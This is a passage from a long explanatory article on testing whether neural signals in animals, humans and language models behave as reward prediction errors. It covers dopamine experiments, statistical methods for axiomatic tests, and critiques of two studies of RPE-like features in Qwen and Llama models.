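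If the stricter rule also covers the certain outcomes, it allows only the order of responses that follows from treating expected reward as a mathematical mean and winning as more rewarding than losing. This requires assuming that people prefer winning $5 to losing it and expect more from better odds. That assumption is hard to dispute for money but less obvious for outcomes such as unfamiliar tastes. The rule does not exclude RPE + k|RPE|, because that signal's responses have the same order as the RPE's.

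### Comparing the inferred rewards with choices

Researchers can also check whether the rewards inferred from a signal agree with what an animal chooses. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) used two monkeys' choices between risky options to estimate the utility of different amounts of reward. When rewards were small, each extra drop added more utility than the last, and the monkeys preferred risk, but when rewards were larger, each extra drop added less, and they avoided it. These utilities predicted which guaranteed amount a monkey would treat as equal to a new gamble. The dopamine neurons' prediction error responses followed the same pattern.

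This shows much more than passing the axioms does, because Stauffer and colleagues derived their reward values from different data and found that the signal matched them.

The same kind of comparison gave a different result for punishment. Goedhoop, van den Boom and colleagues (2022), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction but not value*, exposed rats to loud white noise. The rats avoided places where it played, and they pressed a lever for food more often when the food came with noise at 70 decibels than at 96. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens fell during the noise, but in six rats the fall did not differ detectably between 70 and 96 decibels. Changing the probability of the noise did not affect the fall either.

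If the responses are equal, an RPE model can fit them by giving every noise the same reward value. But those values don't match the rats' choices, which clearly showed that they found some noises worse than others. Dopamine did recover more slowly after an unpredicted noise than after a predicted one, so expectation had some effect. But it is difficult to describe this signal as the difference between how bad the noise was and how bad the rat expected it to be.

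### Errors about things with no value

Some of the strongest evidence that dopamine encodes more than an RPE comes from surprises that are neither good nor bad. In *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (2019), Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues analysed recordings from rats that earned one or three drops of a sweet drink in grape or tropical punch flavour. The rats responded faster for three drops than for one but showed no preference between flavours.

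The 30 neurons identified as likely dopamine neurons fired less when expected drops were missing and more when extra drops arrived, as an RPE should. But they also fired more when only the flavour changed, though the average increase was only just significant. Single neurons did not show which flavour had arrived, but the pattern across all of them did. This was true only for drops whose flavour had changed, and only in the early trials after a change, so the pattern carried information about what the rat had mispredicted and not just what it was tasting. Brain scans of people smelling sweet and savoury food odours gave a similar result in the midbrain, but only on the first trial after a switch.

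Costa and colleagues played rats pairs of sounds, A followed by B and C followed by D, without giving any reward. At first all four sounds raised dopamine in the striatum. The responses to B and D then shrank faster than those to A and C, as if the first sound in each pair had made the second less surprising.

Two further experiments tested simpler explanations. When the order of the sounds was reversed, the responses to B and D immediately returned, which should not have happened if the rats had merely got used to those sounds. Exchanging B and D raised the response to the second sound, although the increase took a few seconds to develop. The exchange should have had no effect if the rats had learned only that some second sound would follow.

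The same recording sites showed an ordinary RPE when one of the sounds later predicted food. Costa and colleagues conclude that dopamine signals errors in predicting many kinds of events, including rewards. They argue that if new sounds were rewarding in themselves, responses to A and C should have grown with training, as responses to the food cue did, but those responses shrank. They accept that their results are compatible with a broad theory of salience that includes how unexpected an event is.

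The $5 experiment could not detect such a signal. Suppose the response to an outcome also includes a term for how unexpected the outcome was, equal to 1 minus its probability. This term is 1 − p for a win and p for a loss, which equals |RPE|/10 in both cases. Adding a multiple of it to the RPE therefore gives RPE + k|RPE|, which passes whenever k is below 1.

But a lottery test could detect it if the prizes were a drop of grape and a drop of punch that the rat likes equally. An RPE signal would give the same response to every outcome. A signal that includes the error about flavour would respond more to grape than to punch when grape has a probability of 0.25, and more to punch than to grape when grape has a probability of 0.75. The lines would cross, violating A1. The flavour switches come close to this test, since each unexpected flavour raised the neurons' firing, but they are not a formal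 test of the axioms because the rats' expectations were changing from trial to trial.

### Errors scaled by uncertainty

Other theories keep the RPE but change how the brain calculates it. *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty* (Gershman, 2017) starts from several findings that simple temporal-difference learning cannot explain. In one, a rat learns that A predicts B and later that B predicts food. Dopamine neurons then respond to A, although A was never paired with food. In another, exposing an animal to a cue before training makes the dopamine response to that cue develop more slowly.

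Gershman explains these results by assuming that the learner tracks how uncertain its predictions are and how they are related. Learning about B then also changes the prediction for A, and repeated exposure to a cue makes the learner more confident that the cue predicts nothing, which slows later learning. The axioms can't test either idea because they don't restrict how people form their expectations.

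A third finding is that dopamine neurons' responses don't always grow with the size of the error. In an experiment by Philippe Tobler and colleagues, each cue led to a particular amount of liquid half the time and to nothing otherwise. The RPE for receiving the liquid is half the amount, so ten times as much liquid produces ten times the RPE. But the neurons' response hardly changed across this tenfold range. Gershman proposes that dopamine encodes the error divided by a measure of uncertainty about the reward, which is greater when the possible rewards are further apart.

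A simplified example is a signal equal to the RPE in the $5 experiment divided by the variance of the winnings. At win probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the variance is 18.75, 25 and 18.75. The responses to a win are then 0.40, 0.20 and 0.13, and the responses to a loss are −0.13, −0.20 and −0.40. If the response to both certain outcomes is 0, this signal passes. With only two prizes, lotteries with the same average also have the same risk, so the experiment cannot test whether risk affects the signal separately from the average.

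With three possible prizes, a prediction error divided by the lottery's variance can violate A2. Suppose two lotteries have prizes of −$5, $0 and $5, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 in the safe lottery and 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45 in the risky one. Both average $0, but their variances are 5 and 22.5. The scaled response to winning $5 is 1 in the safe lottery and 0.22 in the risky one, while the response to losing $5 is −1 in the safe lottery and −0.22 in the risky one. This violates A2 because the win evokes a larger response in the safe lottery, but the loss evokes a larger response in the risky one, since −0.22 is greater than −1.

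### Many expectations at once

In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues proposed that different dopamine neurons signal errors relative to different predictions of the same reward. Under this theory, called distributional reinforcement learning, some neurons learn more from positive errors than from negative ones, which makes their predictions optimistic, and others do the reverse. Together the neurons represent the range of possible rewards as well as the average.

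Take a neuron whose prediction V changes three times as fast after positive errors as after negative ones. For an even chance of winning or losing $5, V settles where the two effects balance:

3(5 − V) = V + 5

This gives V = 2.5, so the neuron's error is 2.5 after a win and −7.5 after a loss. A pessimistic neuron with the opposite ratio settles at −2.5, and its errors are 7.5 and −2.5. For both neurons, V rises with the chance of winning and matches the prize when the outcome is certain. Each neuron therefore passes the $5 test on its own, and so does their average.

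Recording from single neurons in an experiment with three prizes could reveal the difference. If the prizes are −$5, $0 and $5 with equal probability, the optimistic neuron predicts $2 and the pessimistic one predicts −$2. When the prize is $0, the optimistic neuron should then respond less than it does to a guaranteed prize, and the pessimistic neuron should respond more. Each neuron would fit an RPE model, but no single set of reward numbers would fit both. Dabney and colleagues based their case on a similar difference in mice, whose dopamine neurons varied in the amount of reward at which they switched from below-normal to above-normal firing.

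Adam Lowet and colleagues reported in 2025 that activity in the mouse striatum also reflected how much rewards varied, even when their average was the same. Destroying the region's dopamine inputs disrupted the information about variance but not the information about the average. This is evidence that other cells depend on dopamine to represent the range of rewards. Passing the axiomatic tests could not have shown this dependence.

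### Looking back from the reward

Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues posed a more radical challenge in 2022. In temporal-difference learning, an animal uses a cue to predict the reward that will follow. The researchers proposed that it instead looks back from a reward to learn which events tend to precede it. Dopamine would then mark events whose causes are worth learning, rather than errors in predicting reward. In one test, they gave mice sugar water at unpredictable times. The dopamine response to the sugar water grew with repetition, whereas a standard RPE should not grow, because the reward never becomes less expected.

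Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida, Gershman and colleagues replied with an experiment on extra rewards. Mice first learned that an odour predicted water. When extra water then came without warning, the dopamine response to the odour fell. When a second odour came before the extra water, the response did not show this fall. The difference is hard to explain with the backward-looking theory, because the first odour precedes the same share of rewards in both cases.

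A forward-looking learner treats the two cases differently. If the extra rewards come without warning, the time between trials comes to predict reward, so the first odour raises expected reward by less. If a second odour signals the extra rewards, that odour comes to predict much of the reward that the time between trials would otherwise predict. Qian and colleagues showed that temporal-difference learning can explain the results if the model represents the time between trials suitably.

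Namboodiri's group later found that the amount mice learned from each pairing of cue and reward grew in proportion to the time between rewards. Over a fixed period, mice learned as much even when up to 19 of every 20 pairings were removed. Temporal-difference learning with a fixed learning rate does not predict this.

The lottery test is poorly suited to settling the question because it assumes that expectations stay the same, while these theories differ mainly in how animals form them. Once learning is complete, both theories predict that a well-predicted reward will evoke less dopamine than a surprising one. To derive all eight responses, the backward-looking theory would also need a rule for how an animal treats the absence of a reward.

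### What happens when researchers stimulate dopamine neurons?

To find out whether an animal learns from dopamine, researchers have to change the signal. They can do this with optogenetics, which makes chosen cells sensitive to light so that a pulse of light through a thin fibre switches them on or off within a fraction of a second.

In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues studied blocking, in which an animal learns nothing about a new cue because it already expects the reward. They stimulated rats' dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived, and the rats learned about the new cue even though there should have been no natural prediction error at that point. In other experiments, briefly silencing the neurons while an expected reward arrived weakened what rats had learned, as a negative prediction error should.

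These results are strong evidence that dopamine can cause learning, but they do not show that it acts as an RPE. Rats also work for dopamine stimulation, so the light pulse might simply have made the reward better. Stalnaker and colleagues describe an experiment in which dopamine stimulation again caused rats to learn about a blocked cue, after which the researchers made the food less attractive. The rats then responded less to the cue, so they must have connected it with that particular food. If the stimulation had only attached a general value to the cue, changing the food should have had no effect.

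Dopamine can also affect learning that involves no reward. Costa and colleagues cite earlier optogenetic work in which dopamine activity was necessary and sufficient for rats to learn that one neutral cue follows another. They note that this work could not distinguish an error signal from a signal that merely permits learning, or from an effect on attention. Their own recordings help here by showing that the natural dopamine signal depends on which sound the rat had reason to expect.

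In 2023, Luke Coddington, Joshua Dudman and colleagues proposed that dopamine sets how quickly an animal changes its behaviour, while the error itself comes from elsewhere. When they matched their stimulation to the size of natural dopamine responses in mice, the effects fitted this model and not one in which dopamine teaches the animal the value of a cue. Such a signal could still satisfy the axioms if it speeds up learning after unexpectedly good outcomes and slows it down after unexpectedly bad ones.

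Stimulation also differs from the natural signal in its pattern. The flavour experiment suggests that the combination of active neurons carries information about what was unexpected, but a pulse of light activates neurons regardless of that combination. Stalnaker and colleagues suggest that the animal can still learn normally because the food and cues are present during stimulation, and their effects on the neurons may restore some of the missing information.

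## How can exact conditions be tested on noisy data and many candidate signals?

The axioms compare exact numbers, but a scanner or an electrode gives a slightly different reading each time the same prize comes from the same lottery. Caplin and Dean therefore treat each reading as a noisy observation of the true response. They collect many readings for every combination of prize and lottery, then use standard statistical tests to check whether the average responses differ, an approach they call only an obvious first step.

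### Turning the axioms into significance tests

A significance test starts by assuming that two responses are equal, then calculates the probability that noise alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If that probability is below a threshold, usually 5%, researchers conclude that the responses differ. Each comparison under A1 or A2 can therefore show that the first response is larger, show that it is smaller, or be inconclusive.

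Researchers then have to decide how to treat a signal when the data are inconclusive. Under a lenient rule, a signal passes unless it significantly violates an axiom. Dean describes the nucleus accumbens result this way, reporting that after 2,975 trials with 12 people, the researchers could not reject the class of RPE models. But bad data make it easier for a signal to pass under this rule, since a broken scanner that recorded only noise would rarely produce a significant violation.

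A strict rule requires every difference that the theory predicts to be significant. *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* uses this rule and argues that running many tests does not raise the risk of a false pass, because a signal must pass all of them. That is correct for a single signal, but each added test gives a true prediction error another chance to fail. The experiment with three cues needed nine comparisons for each bodily measure. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 95% chance of detecting a real difference, a true prediction error would pass all nine only 63% of the time. If each had an 80% chance, it would pass 13% of the time.

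Talmi and colleagues reduced the number of tests by fitting one slope to the responses to wins and another to the responses to losses. They required both slopes to differ from zero and from each other. A slope uses all the probabilities at once, so it can reveal a trend that comparisons between neighbouring probabilities miss. But it can also hide a response that is out of order. For example, a line fitted to win responses of 7.5, 2.5 and 5 still slopes downwards, even though the third response is larger than the second.

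### Why A3 is hard to confirm

A3 requires two responses to be equal, but an ordinary significance test can only reject equality. If the test finds no difference, the responses may be equal or the experiment may have been too small. This is a serious problem because A3 is the only axiom that rules out a signal of reward alone.

One condition is that certain wins and certain losses produce equal signals. Talmi and colleagues conclude that it is "never possible to test it empirically". As a safeguard, they used a significance threshold of 5% when looking for differences between the two, against 0.5% for their main test. The looser threshold makes a violation easier to find, but with 17 people, the test would still have about a 50% chance of missing a difference half as large as its standard deviation across people.

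No experiment can show that two responses are exactly equal, but one can show that they are nearly equal. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then run two tests, one for whether the true difference is below the margin and one for whether it is above the negative of the margin. The signal passes only if both tests are significant, so noisy data make it less likely to pass.

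Suppose single readings in the $5 experiment vary around the true response with a standard deviation of 20. The responses to a certain win and a certain loss differ by 10 for a signal of reward alone, and we assume they differ by 1 for an almost perfect RPE signal. The table shows how often each signal would pass A3 if the margin is 5.

| Signal | Test | 25 readings of each outcome | 100 readings | 400 readings | 10,000 readings |
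|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | Ordinary | 58% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward alone | Equivalence | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Almost perfect RPE | Ordinary | 95% | 94% | 89% | 6% |
| Almost perfect RPE | Equivalence | 0% | 9% | 88% | 100% |

With 25 readings, the ordinary test fails to reject the wrong signal more than half the time, and with 10,000 it rejects a signal that should pass. The equivalence test avoids both errors, but no signal can pass it until the experiment is large enough.

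The margin is a matter of judgement, because the axioms concern only the order of the responses, not the size of the differences between them. One reasonable choice is a fraction of the difference between the signal's responses to a win and a loss at even odds. That difference is 10 for the RPE in this example. Researchers should fix the margin before they see the data, because otherwise they could pick one that the signal satisfies.

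The Bayes factor, a Bayesian alternative, measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another. To test A3, researchers compare exact equality with a hypothesis about how large the difference might be, such as a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10. If the observed difference is exactly 0, the best possible result for A3, the Bayes factor favours equality by about 2 to 1 with 25 readings of each outcome, 4 to 1 with 100, 7 to 1 with 400 and 35 to 1 with 10,000. Unlike an ordinary test, the Bayes factor distinguishes weak support for equality from strong support.

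That support can be weak, as it was in Hart's rats. At four of six electrodes, a certain reward of four pellets evoked more dopamine than a certain reward of one. This result favours equality, which implies an even split, by only 1.6 to 1 over an alternative in which every proportion is equally likely.

The Bayes factor favors equality more when the alternative allows a wider spread of possible differences. With enough data, it also rejects equality over trivial violations. For example, an observed difference of 1 after 10,000 readings counts against exact equality by about 15 to 1. In large samples it therefore makes more sense to calculate the probability that the difference lies within a margin.

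### Choosing a signal because it looks like an RPE

All these tests assume that researchers chose the signal before looking at its responses. Suppose they start with 10,000 voxels that contain only noise, estimate the eight responses for each, and keep the 100 voxels whose responses rise most steeply with the RPE. The selected voxels' average response to a win will be about 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 standard deviations of the noise at win probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Their average response to a loss at the same probabilities will be about −0.5, −1.0 and −1.5, and their average response to a certain win or a certain loss will be about 0. These averages satisfy all three axioms, but on new data from the same voxels, all eight would be close to 0.

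Caplin, Dean and their co-authors faced this problem when they checked their anatomical region against one chosen by its activity. Dean explains that they looked for activity that correlated with the RPE itself, the difference between the prize and the lottery's expected value. They split the data so that they never tested the region on the readings they had used to choose it.

Searching over time creates the same danger. Talmi and colleagues examined a grid of 64 by 64 points every 5 milliseconds for half a second, or about 400,000 points in total. At a threshold of 0.5%, noise alone would make about 2,000 of them significant, mostly in clumps because neighbouring points share data. To limit these false positives, they reported only clumps above a minimum size.

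*Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* uses a more exact method. The researchers tested every tenth of a second and grouped neighbouring moments that each reached the 5% threshold. They then compared each group's combined strength with the strengths they found after randomly shuffling the condition labels. This corrects for testing many moments, but researchers who test many signals also have to correct for the number of signals.

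### Averaging over different cells

Researchers often average over cells to reduce noise, but this assumes that the cells carry the same signal, which may be false. *Reliable population code for subjective economic value from heterogeneous neuronal signals* found that individual neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in economic choice, carry different value signals.

A region's average signal can fail the axioms even when every cell satisfies them. Suppose half the cells in a region encode the RPE. The other half encode an inverted RPE, responding 1.5 times as strongly as the first half to positive errors and half as strongly to negative ones, so their signal is −(RPE + 0.5|RPE|). Both groups satisfy all three axioms. Averaging them cancels the RPE terms and leaves −0.25|RPE|, an inverted salience signal that violates A1 and A2. A region such as the anterior insula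 could therefore fail the test even if all of its cells encoded prediction errors.

Testing cells one at a time avoids this problem, but it leaves researchers with noisier data and many more signals to test.

### How often does noise pass?

Economists have a standard way to judge whether satisfying an axiom is impressive. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, compared people with simulated consumers who choose at random. R Documentation's *Computes the Bronars power index for a given axiom* defines the Bronars index as the probability that random choices violate the axiom.

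The benchmark also helps when data violate an axiom only slightly. Dean's example is someone who picks Jaffa Cakes over a Kit Kat every day for a year, except once. No fixed utility explains all of those choices. A more useful measure is the largest share of a person's choices that some utility can explain. In an experiment Dean describes, 93 people each made 50 choices. Only 22 were perfectly consistent, but 91 scored above the 95th percentile of random choosers.

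We can calculate the same benchmark for A1 and A2. Take a signal of pure noise with two prizes and three uncertain lotteries, which give six responses. All 720 orders of the six responses are equally likely. To count the orders that pass, suppose first that wins must evoke larger responses than losses, and that responses must fall as winning becomes likelier. Write W1, W2 and W3 for the responses to a win at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and L1, L2 and L3 for the responses to a loss. The rules require W1 > W2 > W3 and L1 > L2 > L3, with each W above the L of the same number. Only five orders, listed from largest to smallest, satisfy them:

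- W1, W2, W3, L1, L2, L3
- W1, W2, L1, W3, L2, L3
- W1, W2, L1, L2, W3, L3
- W1, L1, W2, W3, L2, L3
- W1, L1, W2, L2, W3, L3

A1 and A2 themselves allow 12 combinations of directions, with five orders for each. That gives the 60 permitted orders, or 1 in 12.

A random signal therefore violates A1 or A2 with a probability of 92%, which makes the test fairly strict for one signal chosen in advance, but not strict enough for a search through many. A sparse autoencoder might have 16,384 features. If all of them were noise, about 16,384 × 60/720 = 1,365 would satisfy A1 and A2, and about 16,384 × 5/720 = 114 would also have the expected directions. Adding an ordinary test of A3 would only reduce these counts to about 1,297 and 108, because noise passes it 95% of the time.

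Adding lotteries helps much more. With n uncertain lotteries and two prizes, noise satisfies A1 and A2 with probability 2/(n + 1)! and satisfies them in the expected directions with probability 1/(n!(n + 1)!), where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

| Uncertain lotteries | Chance of satisfying A1 and A2 | Expected passes among 16,384 | Chance with the expected directions | Expected passes among 16,384 |
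|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 5,461 | 1 in 12 | 1,365 |
| 3 | 1 in 12 | 1,365 | 1 in 144 | 114 |
| 4 | 1 in 60 | 273 | 1 in 2,880 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 in 360 | 46 | 1 in 86,400 | 0.2 |

Retesting on independent data also removes most false passes. Noise alone would let each of the 114 features pass again with probability 1/144, so about 0.8 should survive. For the 1,365 features, the first dataset has already fixed which outcome evokes the larger response and how the lotteries rank. If the second dataset must match both, only about nine should survive.

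This matters even when some features truly encode an RPE. If 100 of the 16,384 features do and always pass, the first search with the expected directions returns about 213 features, more than half of them noise. About 101 remain after the second dataset.

Researchers can instead tighten the threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides it by the number of signals, which keeps the chance of any false pass below 5%. For 16,384 features, the threshold becomes about 3 in a million. A test of order alone can't meet that threshold on one dataset with three uncertain lotteries, because noise passes 1 time in 144. A feature would have to pass in three independent datasets, which noise would do about 1 time in 3 million, or in one dataset with six uncertain lotteries. A less strict correction limits the expected share of false passes among the features that pass, which suits a search for candidates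 to test further.

However, pure noise is the easiest alternative to rule out. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) starts by assuming random behaviour and looks for evidence that a consumer is approximately maximising utility. A similar test of a neural signal could show that its responses are not random, but a signal of reward alone isn't random either. If wins always evoke much larger responses than losses and the rest is noise, A1 always holds. A2 then has a 1 in 6 chance of holding, because it only requires the three lotteries to rank the same way for wins and losses. The chance that both responses fall as winning becomes more likely is 1 in 36. These chances are two and four times as high, respectively, as those for pure noise, so a correction based on pure noise is too weak. An equivalence test of A3 addresses this problem, because a signal of reward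 alone fails it.

### What changes in an artificial network

An artificial network gives the same activations each time it receives the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Repeating a prompt therefore adds no information. If 114 noise features pass on one set of prompts, the same 114 will pass when researchers run those prompts again.

The variation comes from the choice of inputs. Researchers can describe a lottery with a 0.25 chance of winning $5 in many ways, by changing the wording, the names or the order of the prizes. Each version may produce a different activation. The response δ(z, p) is then an average over the versions, and the statistical question is whether the result would hold for other versions the researchers could have written.

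The sample size is therefore the number of different descriptions, and similar descriptions count for less. Suppose researchers fill in ten templates with 100 names each, and half the variation in a feature's activation comes from the template. The 1,000 prompts then carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. Fresh data should use new templates, because a feature that responds to a particular phrase may pass the test on every prompt containing that phrase.

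Some wrong features will also pass far more often than chance. A feature might respond positively to the word "won" and negatively to the size of the percentage in the prompt. If every prompt states the chance of winning, this feature satisfies A1 and A2 in the expected directions without representing any expectation of reward. Stating the chance of losing instead in half the prompts would reveal this.

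Prompts are easy to run, so researchers can collect 10,000 readings of each outcome. With that many readings, an ordinary test of A3 would reject almost any active feature, because two average activations are rarely exactly equal. A feature that stays at zero, or any other constant signal, would pass. A useful test of a network therefore needs an equivalence margin for A3 and a minimum difference between the responses to wins and losses.

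## Do language models contain reward prediction errors?

Two groups have reported signals in language models that resemble a reward prediction error. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) describes "value neurons", which predict whether a model will solve a problem, and "dopamine neurons", which track changes in its chance of success as it works. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) describes features that track temporal difference errors while a model learns a game from its prompt. Both groups altered signals inside the model and saw its behaviour change. But neither group tested the axioms, and their experiments provide few of the comparisons that the axioms require.

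### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues set the reward to 1 if a model's final answer to a problem was correct and 0 if it was wrong. They mostly used versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 that other researchers had trained further by reinforcement learning. Their main test was MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A "neuron" here is one number in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the network takes as input and adds to.

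For each layer of the model, they used temporal-difference learning to train a two-layer probe to predict the reward from that layer's activations. They then tested the probe at the end of the question, before the model began its answer.

To see how many neurons the probe needed, the researchers ranked its inputs by the total size of their weights and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe predicted about as well from the top 1% of neurons, called value neurons, as from all of them. The positions of the value neurons were fairly stable across tasks. With only the top 1% kept, more than 60% of the neurons that mattered for either school-level word problems or science questions mattered for both.

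The value neurons predict only modestly well whether the model will solve a problem. A common measure is the probability that a problem the model goes on to solve gets a higher score than one it fails, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Across four models, the value neurons averaged 0.71 on MATH500, using the best level of pruning for each, while question length alone averaged 0.68. The gap was wider on the science questions, at 0.63 against 0.56. At the end of the model's answer, the value neurons mostly scored above 0.8.

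The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model normally solved 75.2% of the MATH500 problems. When Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to 0, accuracy fell to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer, and averaged 20.3% over the four layers they tried. Setting a random 1% of neurons to 0 left accuracy at 74.6% on average.

Some neurons in language models have unusually large activations, and deleting them can hurt performance for reasons unrelated to value. To check for this, the researchers compared the value neurons in one layer with four kinds of unusual component identified in earlier work. Deleting the most damaging of the four lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 percentage points, while deleting the value neurons lowered it by 38.2. The value neurons clearly matter for solving problems, but perhaps not because they predict success. A model that had lost only its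 estimate of its chance of success should still be able to do much of the algebra, yet deleting the value neurons in layer 5 left the model with almost no correct answers.

To find dopamine neurons, the researchers estimated how the model's chance of answering correctly changed over each paragraph of its reasoning. They had the model complete its solution many times from the same point and counted the share of completions that reached the correct answer. If that share rises from 0.2 to 0.7 over a paragraph, the paragraph's TD error is about 0.5. The researchers dropped every paragraph whose error was 0.3 or less in magnitude, trained another probe to predict the remaining errors, and pruned it in the same way.

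A small share of the neurons again predicted about as well as all of them, but the predictions were weak. The rank correlation between predicted and measured errors was 0.28, averaged over all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. With a cut-off of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the correlation was 0.15.

The main example is neuron 1,517 in layer 5 of a larger Qwen model. In one problem that the model seemed unlikely to solve, the neuron's activation peaked where the model found the key steps. In another, it dipped where the model made a mistake after a good start. Deleting the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers moved these peaks and dips, while deleting a random 20% changed little. This is weak evidence of a specific link between the two kinds of neuron, because if deleting 1% of value neurons can ruin a model's answers, deleting 20% probably disrupts much else.

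### Using dopamine neurons to guide a search

Xu and colleagues also used the dopamine probe to improve the model's answers. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four continuations, and they kept the one the probe scored highest. On average across three models, this method solved 72.3% of the MATH500 problems. The next best method, which asked the model how likely each continuation was to be correct, solved 67.3%.

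The average makes the dopamine probe's advantage look more consistent than it was, because different alternatives did best on different models. The probe beat the best alternative for each model by 0.9, 4.0 and 0.4 percentage points. However, a probe trained on MATH500 did transfer to the school-level problems, where it guided a search to 94.4% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the best alternative tested.

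This advantage, whatever its size, cannot show that the probe measures a TD error, because all four continuations start from the same point and the same expectation is subtracted from each. Suppose the model's current chance of success is 0.4 and the continuations would change it to 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The TD errors are −0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, which rank the continuations in the same order as the new chances. A probe that measured only the value of the new position would therefore guide the search equally well.

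Xu and colleagues describe their neurons as coordinates selected by supervised probing, and say the names refer to computational roles similar to those in the brain, not to a biological correspondence. They did not test open-ended writing, where rewards are hard to define, or models with more than 32 billion parameters. They call the deletion results preliminary because probes trained on other responses might select other neurons, and large activations might still explain part of the damage. They credit an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results.

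### TD errors in Llama

Demircan and colleagues looked for TD errors in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta trained only to predict the next piece of text. In their main task, the prompt describes a game in which the player picks left or right, sees an apple or an orange, picks left or right again, and gets some points. The same choices always earn the same points. Llama played 100 runs of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds, and often learned which choices earned the most points.

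The researchers fitted several models to Llama's choices. Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference (TD) learning that stores a predicted value for each action in each situation, fit best. It fit better than a version that uses only immediate rewards and a rule that repeats earlier choices. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each of Llama's 80 layers and correlated every feature with the TD error of the fitted Q-learning model. The strongest correlation was 0.58, for a feature in layer 34.

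Noise is an unlikely explanation. Each autoencoder had room for 16,384 features, but only a few dozen per layer were active, so the search covered a few thousand candidates. Even if each run counted as a single observation, the largest of 3,000 chance correlations would be about 0.35. The feature's activation also jumped when the researchers changed the rules halfway through a run, as a TD error should.

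In a second task, Llama predicted the next moves of 50 Q-learning agents on a 25-square grid from their earlier moves. Every move earned −1 except the one that reached the goal, which earned +1. The researchers picked four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the agents' TD errors.

Those high correlations could arise without an error signal. In a deterministic environment, errors shrink as the agent learns. If an action always earns −1, and an agent that considers only immediate rewards starts with an expectation of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, its error is −1 on the first try, −0.35 after ten tries and −0.12 after 20. A feature that rose as the prompt got longer would correlate with these errors. The study's control replaced the rewards with random values of +1 and −1. Errors from random rewards have no such trend, so the control cannot rule out this explanation.

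When the researchers set the layer-34 feature to 0, Llama played worse and less like a Q-learner. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer did not make its play less like a Q-learner's. Fixing the layer-34 feature at −10 weakened later layers' correlations with values and TD errors. In the grid task, switching off the four selected features made Llama much worse at predicting the agents' moves, while switching off four features with low correlations had little effect. The selected features therefore affect behaviour in these tasks, but these results do not show what the features encode.

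In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a sequence of words produced by a random walk through a network of 15 nodes and predicted the next word. Temporal-difference learning can also learn which nodes tend to follow which. Its errors had a maximum correlation of 0.60 with the autoencoder's features, compared with 0.18 for a measure of how surprising each step was. The highest possible accuracy on the task was 25%, and switching off the best-matching feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

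This is useful evidence against simple surprise, but it comes from the task without rewards. The error there is about where the walk will go next, like the errors about flavours and sounds that researchers found in rats. In the two tasks with rewards, salience would be the obvious alternative explanation, but Demircan and colleagues did not report comparing the signed reward error with its absolute value in either one.

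They acknowledge that their autoencoders are specific to each task, that they studied one family of models, and that they do not know how Llama computes the features. They also note that Llama matches Q-learning imperfectly.

### Checking the claims against A1 and A2

Testing A1 and A2 requires at least two outcomes that can each follow from two different expectations. In the mathematics experiments, each paragraph of reasoning is a unique text that follows from only one starting point. The experiments therefore offer no comparison in which the dopamine neurons could have violated either axiom.

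Researchers could group paragraphs by the measured chance of success before and after each one. Reaching a chance of about 0.9 would count as one prize and reaching about 0.1 as another. To test A1, they would compare the two prizes among paragraphs that start from the same chance. To test A2, they would compare paragraphs that end at the same chance but start from different ones. This assumes that two positions with the same chance of success are equally rewarding, which brings back part of the joint-test problem.

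The game in the Llama study has a similar gap, because each final choice earns only one amount. But a change of rules could fill it. Suppose one action has always earned 9 points and another has always earned 6, and the two amounts then swap without warning. On the first try after the swap, the player gets 6 points when expecting 9, or 9 when expecting 6. Together with the last tries before the swap, this gives four responses:

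| Expectation | Gets 9 points | Gets 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 0 | −3 |
| 6 points | 3 | 0 |

The table shows an RPE's responses. Each column and row gives a comparison for A1 or A2, and the two zeros test A3. Only the first try counts, because the player's expectations change afterwards.

The recordings would also have to show the response to each outcome separately. Demircan and colleagues averaged the Q-learner's TD error over the last four moves in the main task, partly because this matched Llama's activations well, and over all earlier moves in the other tasks. They recorded Llama's activations at the word before each choice, not when the points appeared. A feature that matches such an average may track how the game has been going recently rather than respond to the latest outcome.

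Sparse autoencoders raise a further difficulty with A2. The features in this study can't be negative, so a network that encodes a signed error may need two of them, one active after good surprises and the other after bad ones. As with the one-sided signals in the nucleus accumbens, each would violate A2 on its own, and the error would be the difference between them. An audit should therefore test such pairs as well as single features. *Negative Before Positive* reports that language models process negative outcomes in early layers and positive ones in middle to late layers, which suggests that the two features might be in different layers.

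### Checking the claims against A3

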